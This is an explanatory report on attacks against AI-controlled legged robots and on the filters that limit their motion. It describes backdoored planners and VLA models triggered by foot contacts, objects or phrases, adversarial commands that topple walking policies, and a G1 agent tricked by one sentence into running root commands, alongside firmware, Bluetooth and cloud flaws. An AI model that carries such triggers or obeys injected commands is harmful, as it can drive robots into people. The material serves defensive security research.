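The system used a simulated Unitree Go1 in a room with a green ball and a blue cylinder that represented a human. The planner, a multimodal model, received a map, a list of objects, possible destinations and a summary of the foot contacts. Its training data included examples of normal walking, rough contacts from harmless causes such as bumping into a wall, and contacts from the patch. Only the examples with contacts from the patch were paired with the harmful choice.

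In tests on recorded situations, the planner behaved normally in 98.75% of the cases without unusual contact and chose the attacker's destination in 76.25% of the cases with the patch. It also reacted wrongly to 7.5% of the harmless rough contacts. On a robot that bumps into things daily, these errors could reveal the backdoor before the attacker uses it, or send the robot towards someone by accident.

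The attack doesn't change the locomotion policy or the firmware. A filter that searches prompts and camera images for triggers would miss this one, because it is in the foot-contact data. But the attack works only if the planner receives that data, so an integrator can block this trigger by withholding it from the planner. The simulation doesn't show whether a real Go1's contact patterns would be as easy to tell apart.

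### Backdoors in models that control the movement

A VLA model produces no written plan to inspect. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) reports that the VLA models it examined also cannot refuse requests, because they output only actions. An attacker who shows such a model a false image therefore has no refusal to overcome. The study also trained simple classifiers to separate harmful from harmless instructions using the models' internal activity. The classifiers worked almost perfectly before the robot training and much less well afterwards, especially when the harm was only implied. A checker that reads this internal activity therefore has less information to use.

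*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares backdoors in three VLA models for robot arms. Its own method, BackdoorVLA, changes 4% of the training demonstrations so that a particular object in view, together with a particular phrase in the instruction, triggers a whole sequence of movements chosen by the attacker. In simulation, the complete sequence succeeded in 75% of trials with OpenVLA, 52% with SpatialVLA and 48% with π0-fast. The rates ranged from 10% to 100% between groups of tasks. On a real Franka arm controlled by π0-fast, the attack succeeded half the time.

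Making the robot simply fail is much easier. BadVLA, an older backdoor in the same comparison, had an average success rate of over 98% on each model when triggered by a physical object. This measure can overstate the attack's effect, because it counts every unfinished task as a successful attack, including tasks the model would have failed anyway.

A robot arm that fails a task usually drops a cup, but the same kind of failure could make a humanoid fall on someone if its VLA model also keeps it balanced. The easy attack may therefore be the more dangerous one on such a humanoid. Li and colleagues tested only arms, and their success rates can't be carried over to a humanoid with a different model and different training data.

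Some newer backdoors would be hard to tell from ordinary clumsiness. In *TrapVLA*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models to fail in a chosen way when a text trigger appeared, for example by gripping slightly to one side of an object. Without the trigger, the models performed largely as before, in simulation and on real robots. In *State Backdoor* (2026), the trigger is a slight change in the arm's starting position, so a guard looking for strange objects in the room would find none. *TMT* (2026), a study of detecting backdoors while the robot is running, shows a simulated arm that ignores the groceries it should pack and carries off a box marked as toxic. The arm moves smoothly throughout, so a check for jerky motion would probably miss the attack.

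### Toppling a robot with ordinary speed commands

The locomotion policy has its own weaknesses, even when the multimodal model above it works perfectly. The basic demonstration is *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, in which Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked walking policies for ANYmal, a Swiss robot dog. One was a highly robust policy that a team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in caves and tunnels.

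Researchers trained a second neural network to make the robot fall, restricting it to disturbances that occur in normal use. The network could set forward and sideways speeds of up to 0.5 metres per second and a turning speed of up to 0.5 radians per second. It could also falsify the robot's measured tilt by up to 3 degrees and push on the feet with up to 15 newtons, about the weight of 1.5 kilograms. None of these disturbances toppled the simulated robot alone, but any two together did.

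On the real ANYmal, the experimenters combined speed commands with false tilt readings on flat ground. With errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance, and an automatic stop ended the trial before the robot hit the floor. It stayed up with errors of up to 2 degrees. An error of 3 degrees is realistic, since the robot's estimate of its tilt was at times off by almost that much during normal indoor walking. But an attacker doesn't time natural errors, so they are less dangerous than planned ones.

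Ordinary tests would have missed such weaknesses. On a simpler walking policy, four standard tests with random pushes of up to 100 newtons caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while the trained attack succeeded every time. Shi and colleagues also gave 100 volunteers with a robotics background five minutes each to topple the simulated robot by joystick, and three succeeded.

A command filter between the multimodal model and the policy would let these commands through. The speeds are lower than Spot's default and change gradually, by at most 0.05 metres per second every 0.02 seconds, so a full swing from forwards to backwards takes 0.4 seconds. The commands are dangerous because of how they coincide with the position of the legs and the error in the tilt reading, which a filter that checks only speeds can't detect. The false tilt reading enters the policy from the robot's sensors, so it never passes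 through the filter.

The attacking network adjusted its output 50 times a second, which is far too fast for the multimodal model to match by issuing speed commands itself. But a model that writes and runs code could start a program that is fast enough. In the comparison with the volunteers, five adjustments a second were enough to topple a robot using the simpler policy, though that attack also included pushes. An attacker would probably need a copy of the robot's walking policy to practise on.

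Since false tilt readings alone did not topple the robot, limiting how fast speed commands can change might help. Shi and colleagues did not test this. Instead, they retrained the policy with a 5% chance of facing the attack. New attacks then failed, even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees, and the robot followed speed commands about as accurately as before. But in an earlier experiment with the simpler policy, after retraining against pushes from one side, a new attack toppled the robot with pushes from the other.

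Two papers from 2025 extend these methods. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* compares a newer trained attack with random noise and older methods on a simulated ANYmal. *Keep on Going* uses attacks to make a walking policy for the Unitree G1 more robust. Its attacking network disturbs the robot's sensing of its own body, the terrain map from the lidar, the policy's output, and the stiffness, damping and torque at the joints. Most of these disturbances act at a lower level of control than the speed command, so a filter on the multimodal model's output cannot block them.

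Of this section's results, those on walking policies apply most directly to the robots on sale, because makers train many of their policies in a similar way. The exact thresholds are specific to ANYmal and its policies. A Go2 may tolerate more or less, and a humanoid on two feet has less margin for error. Sabouri estimates that corrupted sensor data can destabilise a four-legged robot within 50 milliseconds, whereas a wheeled robot can cope for more than half a second. An integrator who uses the maker's walking software depends on the maker to retrain it.

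## Wireless, cloud and firmware flaws and their link to the model

A jailbreak or a hostile sign works only if the model complies, but an attacker with root access to the robot's main computer can bypass the model and send movement commands directly. If the model can run commands on that computer, an attacker may also gain root access by manipulating the model, without finding any other flaw.

### What root access bypasses

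An attacker with root access can bypass the model, even if the model would refuse every harmful request. The attacker can also stop, edit or replace a command filter that runs on the same computer.

Moving the filter to a second computer helps only if every motor command has to pass through the filter. On the G1, a computer called the Locomotion PC controls the motors, camera and speaker, according to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026). A filter on an add-on computer would check what the model sends to the Locomotion PC, but not what an attacker on the Locomotion PC sends to the motors.

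An attack may also leave the owner unable to use the handheld controller. Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* describes a demonstration by Qu Shipei of the security company Darknavy, one of the researchers behind *Skynet Starter Kit*. Qu took over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. The robot stopped responding to its controller, then rushed at the reporter swinging its fist. A colleague explained that the attacker first takes control remotely and then drives the motors directly, bypassing the official controller. Safeguards still work after such an attack if the compromised computer can't change them, such as a mechanical clutch or a wired stop that cuts the motor power.

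An attacker with root access can also deceive the model while leaving it in control of the robot. The attacks with altered camera images and false lidar readings required access to data inside the robot, which root access provides. In *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, Paganini (2026) reports a warning from Olivier Laflamme, a security researcher who found several of the flaws described below, that an attacker could replace the G1's onboard AI models, tamper with its perception or turn off collision detection. Laflamme says the robot weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms).

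### The audit of the Go2

In December 2025, Huang and colleagues, from Shandong University and City University of Hong Kong, published an audit of the Go2 that covered more than its AI. They recorded its Bluetooth and network traffic, reverse-engineered the phone app, tested the cloud service and examined the debugging ports. They found ten flaws in three layers.

| Layer | Flaws | Where the attacker has to be |
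|---|---|---|
| Sensors and control modules | One encryption key for every robot; a set-up greeting that never changes; exposed Wi-Fi passwords; an app that accepts any server as genuine; a default login password | In Bluetooth range, on the robot's network, or between the app and the cloud |
| Core components | Refusals that depend on the language; a phone app that relays other apps' commands; robots that the wrong account can claim; owners whom an outsider can remove | Near the microphone, on the owner's phone, or online |
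| Expansion interfaces | Firmware that anyone can copy or replace | At the robot, with a cable |

Several of these flaws make others worse. Because all Go2 robots used the same key, someone who extracted it once could read or forge set-up messages for any of them, and so learn the Wi-Fi password. The cloud service registered an unclaimed robot to the first person who requested it, without requiring proof that they had it, so an attacker could claim a new Go2 before its buyer finished setting it up.

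The default password most directly weakens the model's protections. The robot didn't make its owner change it, and anyone on the same network who knew it could log in, disable safety software and replace the control programs. The phone app passed on movement commands from other apps on the phone without checking who had sent them, so a malicious app could also have made the robot walk without going through the voice assistant. Someone with a cable could install altered firmware, and the owner would have no way to check whether the robot's software was genuine.

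Only one of the ten flaws concerned the model itself. The assistant refused inappropriate requests in English, but answered equivalent ones in Chinese with insults and unrestrained role-play. Huang and colleagues suspect that the two languages go through different filters or different models. They show one example and do not say how many trials they ran. The failures in this test were only in speech. The RoboPAIR tests had already shown that users could get the assistant to move in harmful ways, but no one has yet tested whether Chinese makes that easier.

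Huang and colleagues conclude that the main risks come from the system around the model. Their results support this, since nine of the ten flaws they found lie outside the model and some bypass it completely. But the count partly reflects where they looked, because they examined the radio links, app, cloud service and hardware in detail but tested the assistant with only a few prompts. They also didn't estimate how likely an attacker is to use each flaw. Replacing the firmware requires a cable and some time alone with the robot, while the RoboPAIR attacks on the Go2 required only speaking prepared requests to it.

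The two kinds of weakness also differ in how long they last. A maker can replace a shared key with an update, but no known update reliably stops a model from obeying a persuasive stranger. The conclusion therefore applies better to an unpatched robot near a skilled attacker than to a patched one that takes requests from the public.

Other researchers had already published the shared key and the unchanging greeting as part of an attack called UniPwn, although the audit presents all ten flaws as previously undocumented.

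### UniPwn, September 2025

Security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, an exploit for Unitree robots, on 20 September 2025. It affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The attacker only had to be in Bluetooth range. The robots receive their Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth, and a shared key let the attacker pass as the owner. The robots did not check the settings they received, so the attacker could use them to run commands as root.

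One flaw could affect both Unitree's robot dogs and its humanoids because they use related firmware. *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the UniPwn entry in the vulnerability database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, traces all of the firmware to a single codebase with two main branches, one for the G1 humanoid and one for the Go2 robot dog.

Makris and Finisterre's published demonstration only rebooted the robot. Makris said an attacker could instead hide a program in the start-up routine to send out data and block new firmware. A later patch would then be useless on robots already compromised. Makris was also concerned about the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2 and had not responded to a warning.

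Unitree handled the report badly. The researchers first contacted the company in May, and it stopped answering in July. On 29 September, after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

### A sentence that led to root access, December 2025

At the 39th Chaos Communication Congress (39C3), a hacker conference in Hamburg, Qu and colleagues showed that an attacker could use one spoken or typed sentence to make the AI agent on a G1 run system commands as root. The agent uses a ChatGPT model to turn spoken requests into actions, according to heise's *39C3*. By also exploiting a flaw in Unitree's cloud service, the researchers could take over any G1 connected to the internet, including its camera and speaker.

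This result depended partly on the wording of the sentence and partly on the agent's ability to run system commands with root privileges. If the agent had been able to call only a few named movements, the same sentence could at worst have produced a bad movement. This is the clearest case against treating model risks and system risks separately, because the attack needed both a model that followed the instruction and an operating system that gave the agent excessive privileges.

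Running the agent's commands under a restricted account would limit the damage, but this protection depends on the operating system, and AI models have become good at finding flaws in operating systems. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models found a flaw in macOS, since patched, that let any local user gain root access. The models were looking for flaws on Anthropic's behalf, not controlling a robot, and a robot's operating system differs from macOS. Still, an integrator who lets a capable model run code should plan for the account's restrictions to fail.

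The talk also covered the G1's radio controller, whose signal was unencrypted and only weakly authenticated. In a recorded demonstration, the team steered a G1 they had never touched, without knowing its pairing password. The commands did not pass through a model, so a model's refusals could not have stopped the attack.

The researchers also altered the firmware of the G1 Air, a cheaper version in which Unitree had disabled some complex movements. They could unlock those movements after about two weeks of work on the code that protected the control software. They then made the robot punch a test dummy whenever it heard a codeword. The codeword trigger resembles a backdoor in a model, but it was in the firmware, so testing the model for hidden triggers wouldn't have found it.

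### Two flaws in the Go2, February 2026

The next two disclosures, CVE-2026-27509 and CVE-2026-27510, concerned the Go2. Laflamme (2026) describes them in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* and shares credit for them with a colleague, Ruikai. Both attacks misuse a service that runs small programs on the robot.

An attacker can exploit CVE-2026-27509 without a login, but needs network access to the robot's internal message system. To exploit CVE-2026-27510, an attacker changes the ready-made action blocks that the phone app stores. Both flaws give root access. In the demonstrations, the planted program stayed on the robot and ran when someone pressed a particular button combination on the handheld controller, so the owner could have triggered it by accident.

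Neither attack uses AI, but both exploit a service that works like a tool for running a model's code. It takes a program from elsewhere and runs it, in this case as root. An integrator who connected a model through this service would give the model root access, even if they only wanted it to run short movement programs.

Unitree responded much better than it had to UniPwn. Its security team answered within a day, reproduced both attacks, and in November 2025 opened an official centre for reporting flaws. It also tightened its review of the programs users upload to its marketplace. The process still had a serious lapse. A researcher at another security lab posted on X a technical report that Laflamme had shared only with Unitree. The researcher apparently did not know that it was confidential.

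### UniBLEed and the chat component, August 2026

Laflamme published UniBLEed on 27 August 2026, after about three months of work on the G1 EDU, the developer version of the humanoid. UniBLEed consists of two separate attacks that each give root access to the Locomotion PC. According to Хакер, the flaws affect firmware 1.4.5 to 1.5.2, and Laflamme reproduced them on four robots.

The first, CVE-2026-76639, is in the component that runs the robot's AI chat. This component accepts files as background knowledge for the chatbot, but it hardly checked where it saved them. An attacker on the robot's network could plant a file that another service then ran as root.

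The flaw arose because someone added an upload function for the chatbot and connected it to a computer that also controls the motors. The attacker didn't have to persuade the model of anything, so the attack would have worked even if the chatbot had refused every request. The 39C3 attack, by contrast, succeeded because the agent obeyed. Adding a model to a robot therefore creates both risks, and refusal training addresses only the risk that the model will obey an attacker.

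The second attack, CVE-2026-76640, started from Bluetooth range. The robot accepted the first contact without pairing but required a key for the later set-up functions. Unitree's cloud service would give that key to anyone with a Unitree account because it didn't check whether the account owned the robot (The Hacker News, *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). A memory error in the robot's Bluetooth software then allowed root access. None of these flaws involved AI, but Laflamme used the flaw in the AI chat component to make the attack reliable.

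Unitree paid Laflamme $5,000 for the two attacks, and Laflamme called the cooperation close to ideal. Whether the attacks work on the ordinary G1 or on other Unitree robots is unconfirmed.

### What Unitree had fixed by December 2026

| Flaw | Robots | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UniPwn | Go2, B2, G1, H1 | Unitree announced most fixes in September 2025; the fixed version for each model is unclear |
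| AI agent that ran commands as root | G1 | No confirmed fix |
| Unencrypted radio controller | G1 | Open on existing robots; Unitree says only new hardware can fix it |
| CVE-2026-27509 | Go2 | Laflamme's original attack failed on ordinary version 1.1.11; likely to stay open on the EDU version |
| CVE-2026-27510 | Go2 | Patched in version 1.1.13, February 2026 |
| UniBLEed | G1 EDU | Cloud check added in July 2026; firmware 1.5.5.0, from September, reportedly blocks the attack |

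In late August, The Hacker News could not verify that any firmware version fixed UniBLEed. Modern Robotics reported on 4 December that Unitree had released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, though Laflamme had not checked whether it works. The cloud fix makes the attack harder even on robots without the new firmware, because an attacker now needs either an account linked to that robot or a key obtained earlier.

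Announced fixes also don't reach every robot. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, May 2026) shows the YouTuber Benn Jordan running commands on a Unitree robot dog through its Wi-Fi password field, the same kind of flaw as UniPwn. The demonstration shows that an attacker can still find a vulnerable robot, but it doesn't show how many owners have updated.

Laflamme expects CVE-2026-27509 to remain open on the EDU version of the Go2 because developers buy that version to run their own programs on the robot. Some of these developers want to connect a multimodal model. The robots most likely to be running an experimental model may therefore also be the ones that accept commands from any program on the network. Their owners can reduce the risk by keeping strangers off that network.

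### Spread from robot to robot

Makris and Finisterre called UniPwn "wormable", meaning that a compromised robot could find others in Bluetooth range and take them over without human help. They had good reason to, since the robots all used the same key and the attack needed only Bluetooth. But they inferred this from how the flaw works, not from an outbreak or a large test. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* points out that real spread would also depend on how owners configure, update and operate their robots.

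Darknavy took over a humanoid robot with spoken commands at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai, then used it to attack a second robot by short-range radio. The second robot had no network connection, yet the attackers controlled it within minutes, according to Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*. A robot without a microphone or a model could be hijacked the same way if a robot with a voice assistant were nearby.

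Laflamme tested the spread of UniBLEed on two G1s in one room. Unitree's cloud fix has since stopped the exact method used, but it probably protects strangers' robots better than it protects a fleet with a single owner. If a company has linked all its robots to one account, an attacker who gets into that account could obtain the key to every robot.

All of these tests show an infection passing from one robot to another only once. An infection keeps spreading only if each infected robot passes it to more than one other on average, and a test with two robots can't show whether that would happen. It would depend on how many vulnerable robots come within radio range of each other. Having several in range is rare in private homes but normal in a robotics laboratory or a warehouse. Legged robots could spread an infection more easily because a compromised robot can walk within range of others.

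### Data sent to outside servers

Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, found that Unitree's robots send operating data to servers in China without notifying their owners. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), an assessment of Unitree's G1, also criticises the lack of explicit consent or notification.

The contents of the data are less certain. IEEE Spectrum says only that they could include sound, images and spatial data. *Hacking Embodied AI*, a report from the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, gives the rates at which the G1 sent data out and calls this "exfiltration", a word that normally means theft. But makers also collect harmless readings, such as battery levels and motor temperatures, to maintain their products. The rate helps to indicate what was sent, because live video takes far more bandwidth than a list of temperatures,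 but it can't show what a small stream contains or what the company does with the data. In its September 2025 statement, Unitree acknowledged "network-related issues" without being more specific.

It is harder to tell whether a robot is leaking data if its multimodal model runs on another company's servers, because the robot has to send out the user's words, and often camera images, to work. An owner who monitors the network can't treat every outgoing image as a leak and has to know which server each one is meant for. The owner's consent to data collection by the robot maker doesn't cover collection by the model provider, and visitors may not have agreed to either.

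Mayoral-Vilches advises owners to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth. This would stop most of the attacks described here and block the outgoing data. It would also cut the robot off from an online model, so the owner would have to run a model locally or allow connections only to the model provider's servers.

Outgoing connections can also give an attacker a new target. In the G1 assessment, the researchers ran a cybersecurity AI agent on the robot itself and had it map Unitree's cloud systems and prepare an attack on them. They present this as a way for a compromised humanoid to move from collecting data to attacking other systems. The agent did not launch the attack, so the test is not evidence that it would have succeeded.

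### Robots from other makers

Mayoral-Vilches says researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to get. The number of published flaws therefore doesn't show how Unitree's security compares with that of makers whose robots few outsiders have tested. When Darknavy examined a Lite-series robot dog from another Chinese company, Deep Robotics, the team gained control within an hour.

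Ghost Robotics makes the Vision 60, a robot dog for armed forces and security teams. INCIBE published one set of flaws in *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) and three more in a July 2026 advisory of the same title. According to the later advisory, anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without logging in, then watch the cameras, steer the robot and use its emergency stop. The second flaw let a modified app join the operator's session unnoticed. The third let an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control.

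These flaws do not depend on AI either. If an integrator added a multimodal model to a Vision 60, the model's refusals would not stop someone who had opened the administration page. An operator who relied on the app for the emergency stop could also lose it when they needed it. INCIBE reported no solution in July, and Modern Robotics still described the flaws as unfixed in December.

The 39C3 speakers contrasted Unitree with Boston Dynamics, which has published detailed security concepts for Spot. Boston Dynamics' documents describe protections that Unitree's robots lacked in these tests, such as controlled access for programs, but a maker's description of its own design is weaker evidence than an independent attempt to break it.

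The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a database of disclosed flaws on 2 December 2026. Of its 255 records on robots specifically, 167 describe flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network without a login or any action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255, or about half, compared with 90% for AI software. An integrator who uses AI software to control a robot is therefore more likely to find a confirmed patch for the software than for the robot, although some of the remaining robot flaws may have undocumented fixes.

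## Motion limits and safety filters beneath the model

Some bad commands will reach a robot's motion software, whether because an attacker manipulated the model or because the model misread the scene. By then a command is a few numbers, such as 1.5 metres per second forward with no turn. A program can check these numbers against fixed limits, such as a top speed of 1.0 metres per second, without any information about why the model chose them, so persuasive text written on a wall has no effect on the check. But the program can't detect a harmful purpose either, so it only helps when the harm is detectable from the movement itself.

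### Clamps, rate limits, permitted areas and timers

A clamp replaces any number outside a fixed range with the nearest number inside it. With an upper limit of 0.8 metres per second, a request for 1.5 becomes 0.8, and a request for 0.6 passes unchanged. A clamp takes one line of code but can still be written incorrectly. If the program clamps forward and sideways speed separately at 1 metre per second each, the robot can still move diagonally at 1.4. The program also has to reject outputs that aren't valid numbers. In most programming languages, any greater-than or less-than comparison with the special value "not a number" is false, so a carelessly written clamp lets that value through.

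A rate limit restricts how much a command may differ from the one before it. At 50 commands a second and a limit of 1 metre per second squared, each commanded speed may differ from the last by at most 0.02 metres per second. Rate limits matter more for legged robots than for wheeled ones, because abrupt changes in speed upset a legged robot's balance. The speed commands in the attack on ANYmal changed at up to 2.5 metres per second squared. A limit of 1 would have cut that maximum by more than half, but it is unknown whether the robot would have stayed upright.

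The limit on deceleration needs to be higher than the limit on acceleration. At 1 metre per second squared, a robot walking at 1.5 metres per second takes 1.5 seconds and 1.1 metres to stop. But the integrator can't simply remove the limit for braking. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a Siemens study of a G1 (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), points out that too abrupt a halt can itself make a humanoid fall. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to put that foot down before it can stand still, so its shortest stopping time depends on where it is in its step.

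To keep a robot inside a permitted area, a program compares the robot's estimated position with a boundary on a map and blocks movement across it. The robot has to start braking before it reaches the boundary. If it needs 0.9 metres to stop and its position estimate may be off by 0.2 metres, it should start braking at least 1.1 metres away. A permitted area can keep a robot dog out of a nursery, but it doesn't protect a child who comes out into the corridor. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a "safety envelope" that can combine a top speed, permitted positions and a minimum distance from obstacles. The researchers used an envelope on a wheeled rover because it can be hard to write equations that cover every dangerous situation.

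A watchdog checks the age of a command rather than its size. In the Siemens study, a factory safety controller sent messages to the G1 over a wireless link, and the robot had to stand still if none arrived within a timeout of at most 192 milliseconds. The experimenters interrupted the link in four ways, three times each. The G1 reached a balanced standstill every time, but took 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. Even with a short timeout, a robot walking at 1 metre per second could therefore travel more than a metre before stopping.

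None of these limits depends on how close the nearest person is. A speed limit suited to an empty corridor is too high beside someone's legs, and one low enough to be safe near people would make the robot nearly useless.

### A filter that makes the smallest safe change

A safety filter solves this by tightening the limit as the robot gets closer to an obstacle. Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula that scores how safe the robot's current state is. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrated the method on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping in cars. For avoiding obstacles, the score can be a safety index:

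$$\varphi = d_{\min} - d$$

Here *d* is the clearance (the distance to the obstacle) and *d*<sub>min</sub> is the required clearance. The index is negative when the robot has room to spare, zero at the limit and positive when the robot is too close. The filter then solves this problem many times a second:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \lVert u - u_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot\varphi(x,u) \le -\lambda\,\varphi(x)$$

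- *u*<sub>ref</sub> is the motion that the model or another program requested.
- *u* is any motion the filter could send instead, and *U* is the set of motions the robot's limits allow.
- *u*<sub>safe</sub> is the motion the filter sends. It is the one closest to the request (the "arg min" of the squared difference) that meets the condition on the right.
- *x* is the current state, such as the positions and speeds of the robot and the obstacle.
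- *φ̇* is the rate at which the index would change under the motion *u*.
- *λ* is the gain, a positive number that sets how quickly the robot may use up its remaining room.

If the request already meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Some papers use *h* = −*φ*, which is positive when the robot is safe, and write the same condition as *ḣ* ≥ −*λh*.

Suppose a robot dog is 1.2 metres from an obstacle, the required clearance is 0.5 metres and the gain is 1 per second. The index is 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7 metres. When the robot walks straight at the obstacle, the index rises at exactly the walking speed, so the condition becomes

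$$u \le -1 \times (-0.7) = 0.7\ \text{m/s}$$

The filter cuts a requested speed of 1.5 metres per second to 0.7, and the limit keeps falling as the robot gets closer. After one second of walking at the limit, the robot has 0.26 metres of spare room and may walk at 0.26 metres per second. In this idealised calculation, the robot gets ever closer to the required clearance but never crosses it.

If the obstacle moves and the clearance drops to 0.4 metres, the index becomes positive and the condition requires the robot to back away at 0.1 metres per second or more. If there is also a wall 0.4 metres behind the robot, a second condition requires it to move forward, and no command satisfies both. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, show how to calculate in advance where a solution exists, for systems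 with linear equations and safety limits. A walking robot isn't such a system, so its integrator has to decide what it does when no command satisfies the filter. It could stand still, which at least makes neither distance smaller.

### Delay and braking

The calculation above assumes that the robot changes speed instantly. Suppose instead that it is already walking at *v* = 1.5 metres per second when it is 1.2 metres from the obstacle, that it takes *t* = 0.2 seconds to react, and that it brakes at *b* = 2 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

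$$s = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 0.30 + 0.56 = 0.86\ \text{m}$$

The robot ends 0.34 metres from the obstacle, 0.16 metres less than the required clearance. The filter commands 0.7 metres per second at once, but the robot cannot execute the command.

This would not have happened with a gain of 1 and an obstacle in view from far off, because the filter would have begun to slow the robot at a clearance of 2 metres, leaving 1.5 metres for a stop that takes 0.86. The danger arises when a person steps out of a doorway 1.2 metres ahead. Too high a gain has a similar effect. At 2 per second, the filter allows the full 1.5 metres per second until the clearance is 1.25 metres, and even if the robot then brakes as hard as it can, it stops 0.39 metres from the obstacle. Too low a gain makes the robot less useful. At 0.5 per second, it could approach at no more than 0.35 metres per second from 1.2 metres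 away, and it might take a long time to get through a furnished room.

### Filters on a walking Go2 and G1

In *Layered Safety*, Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026) tested filters on the speed commands of a real Go2 and a real G1. The filters sat between the speed request and the robot's own walking software, and needed no information about the robot's joints. An integrator could place a filter in the same position beneath a multimodal model. Onboard software turned lidar readings into a map of occupied ground and calculated a smooth safety function that was zero at the edge of each obstacle and positive in free space.

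The team compared a real-time filter, which corrects only the current command, with a predictive filter, which plans a short path ahead but runs more slowly. A layered version passed the predictive filter's command through the real-time filter. The team rolled balls at the robot and counted how often it dodged them.

| Test | Real-time filter | Predictive filter | Both in layers |
|---|---|---|---|
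| Go2, one ball at 1.0 m/s | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Go2, one ball at 1.5 m/s | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| Go2, two balls at 1.0 m/s | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Go2, three balls at 1.5 m/s | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| G1, one ball at 1.1 m/s | 100% | 60% | 100% |

As in the braking example, the real-time filter did badly against the fast ball because its simple model assumed that the robot could reach any speed instantly, so it reacted too late. These rates appear to come from about ten trials each, so small differences mean little, but a rise from 30% to 100% is unlikely to be chance. With three balls, even the layered filter failed in one trial out of five.

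The results also depended on the map, because a filter can't keep the robot away from an obstacle that the map is missing. When the team marked each lidar reading on a grid, the map covered only 11% of the area that a rolling ball occupied. Their own method, which smooths the readings and carries them over from one scan to the next, covered 98%. The mathematical guarantee also requires the robot to follow its speed commands accurately. Makers don't usually publish figures for this, and Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest starting with cautious settings and loosening them gradually.

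Filters can also work on the whole body. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* reports simulations of the humanoid TOCABI. Without a filter, the left hand overlapped the torso by more than 5 centimetres and the feet overlapped each other by more than 3, so a real robot would have struck itself. With the filter, the parts stayed apart even though the filter's model of the robot was slightly wrong.

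### Ordinary requests that defeat a filter

A user can make a filter fail without touching its software by requesting a harmless task at the wrong moment. In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this attack on seven filters for humanoids. The attacker is one of several people allowed to give the robot tasks, such as a visitor in a hospital. The robot already has a task it can complete safely, and the visitor adds another that it can also complete safely, such as fetching a glass of water. The added task leaves the robot in a different posture, and the filter fails when the robot resumes the original task from that posture.

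The filters differ in when they act and in how fast the safety index has to fall, which Bao and colleagues call the escape rate.

| Filter | When it acts | Required escape rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe set algorithm | At or beyond the safety limit | Constant once beyond the limit |
| Sublevel safe set | At or beyond the safety limit | Grows with the size of the violation |
| Control barrier function | All the time | Grows with the violation; inside the limit, the index may rise slowly |
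| Relaxed versions of these three | Roughly as above | May fall short, at a penalty weighed against following the request |
| Projected safe set algorithm | At or beyond the safety limit | Constant, but reduced by the smallest possible amount if the robot can't meet it |

The escape can be too slow. Filters for machines with momentum often include speed in the index, so that a fast approach counts as dangerous earlier:

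$$\varphi = d_{\min} - d - k\,\dot d$$

Here *ḋ* is the rate at which the clearance changes, which is negative during an approach, and *k* sets the weight given to speed. Take the robot from the braking example at the end of its 0.2-second delay, 0.9 metres from the obstacle and still moving at 1.5 metres per second. With *k* at 1 second, the approach raises the index by 1.5 metres per second and full braking lowers it by 2, so it falls at 0.5. If the required escape rate is also 0.5, the robot meets the requirement throughout braking. However, the distance keeps shrinking while the index falls, and the robot stops 0.34 metres from the obstacle, inside the required clearance. At a higher speed, the robot could hit the obstacle while still meeting the requirement, if the required escape rate were low enough.

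Raising the escape rate leads to the other failure, too little control authority. Control authority, *C*, is the largest fall in the index that any permitted command can produce. With *D* as the required escape rate and *r* as the rate at which the robot's existing motion raises the index, the filter has a solution only if

$$C - D - r \ge 0$$

In the example, *C* is 2 and *r* is 1.5. If the integrator sets *D* to 1, the result is −0.5 and no permitted command is good enough. The highest possible escape rate is 0.5, which is too slow. The requested motion doesn't appear in this inequality, so a better request from the model would not help once the robot is in that state.

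On a humanoid, control authority can also change suddenly. In one simulated case, the part of the arm closest to the obstacle switched between the wrist and the elbow, which respond differently to the joints. A low escape rate let the arm hit the obstacle, a moderate one prevented the collision, and a high one let the attack succeed again because the filter could no longer find a solution. The workable range was narrow, and it differs between tasks and obstacle positions.

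All seven filters calculate only the next command, so they can solve the present problem with a movement that leaves the robot with no safe option a moment later. A filter that looked further ahead might avoid such states.

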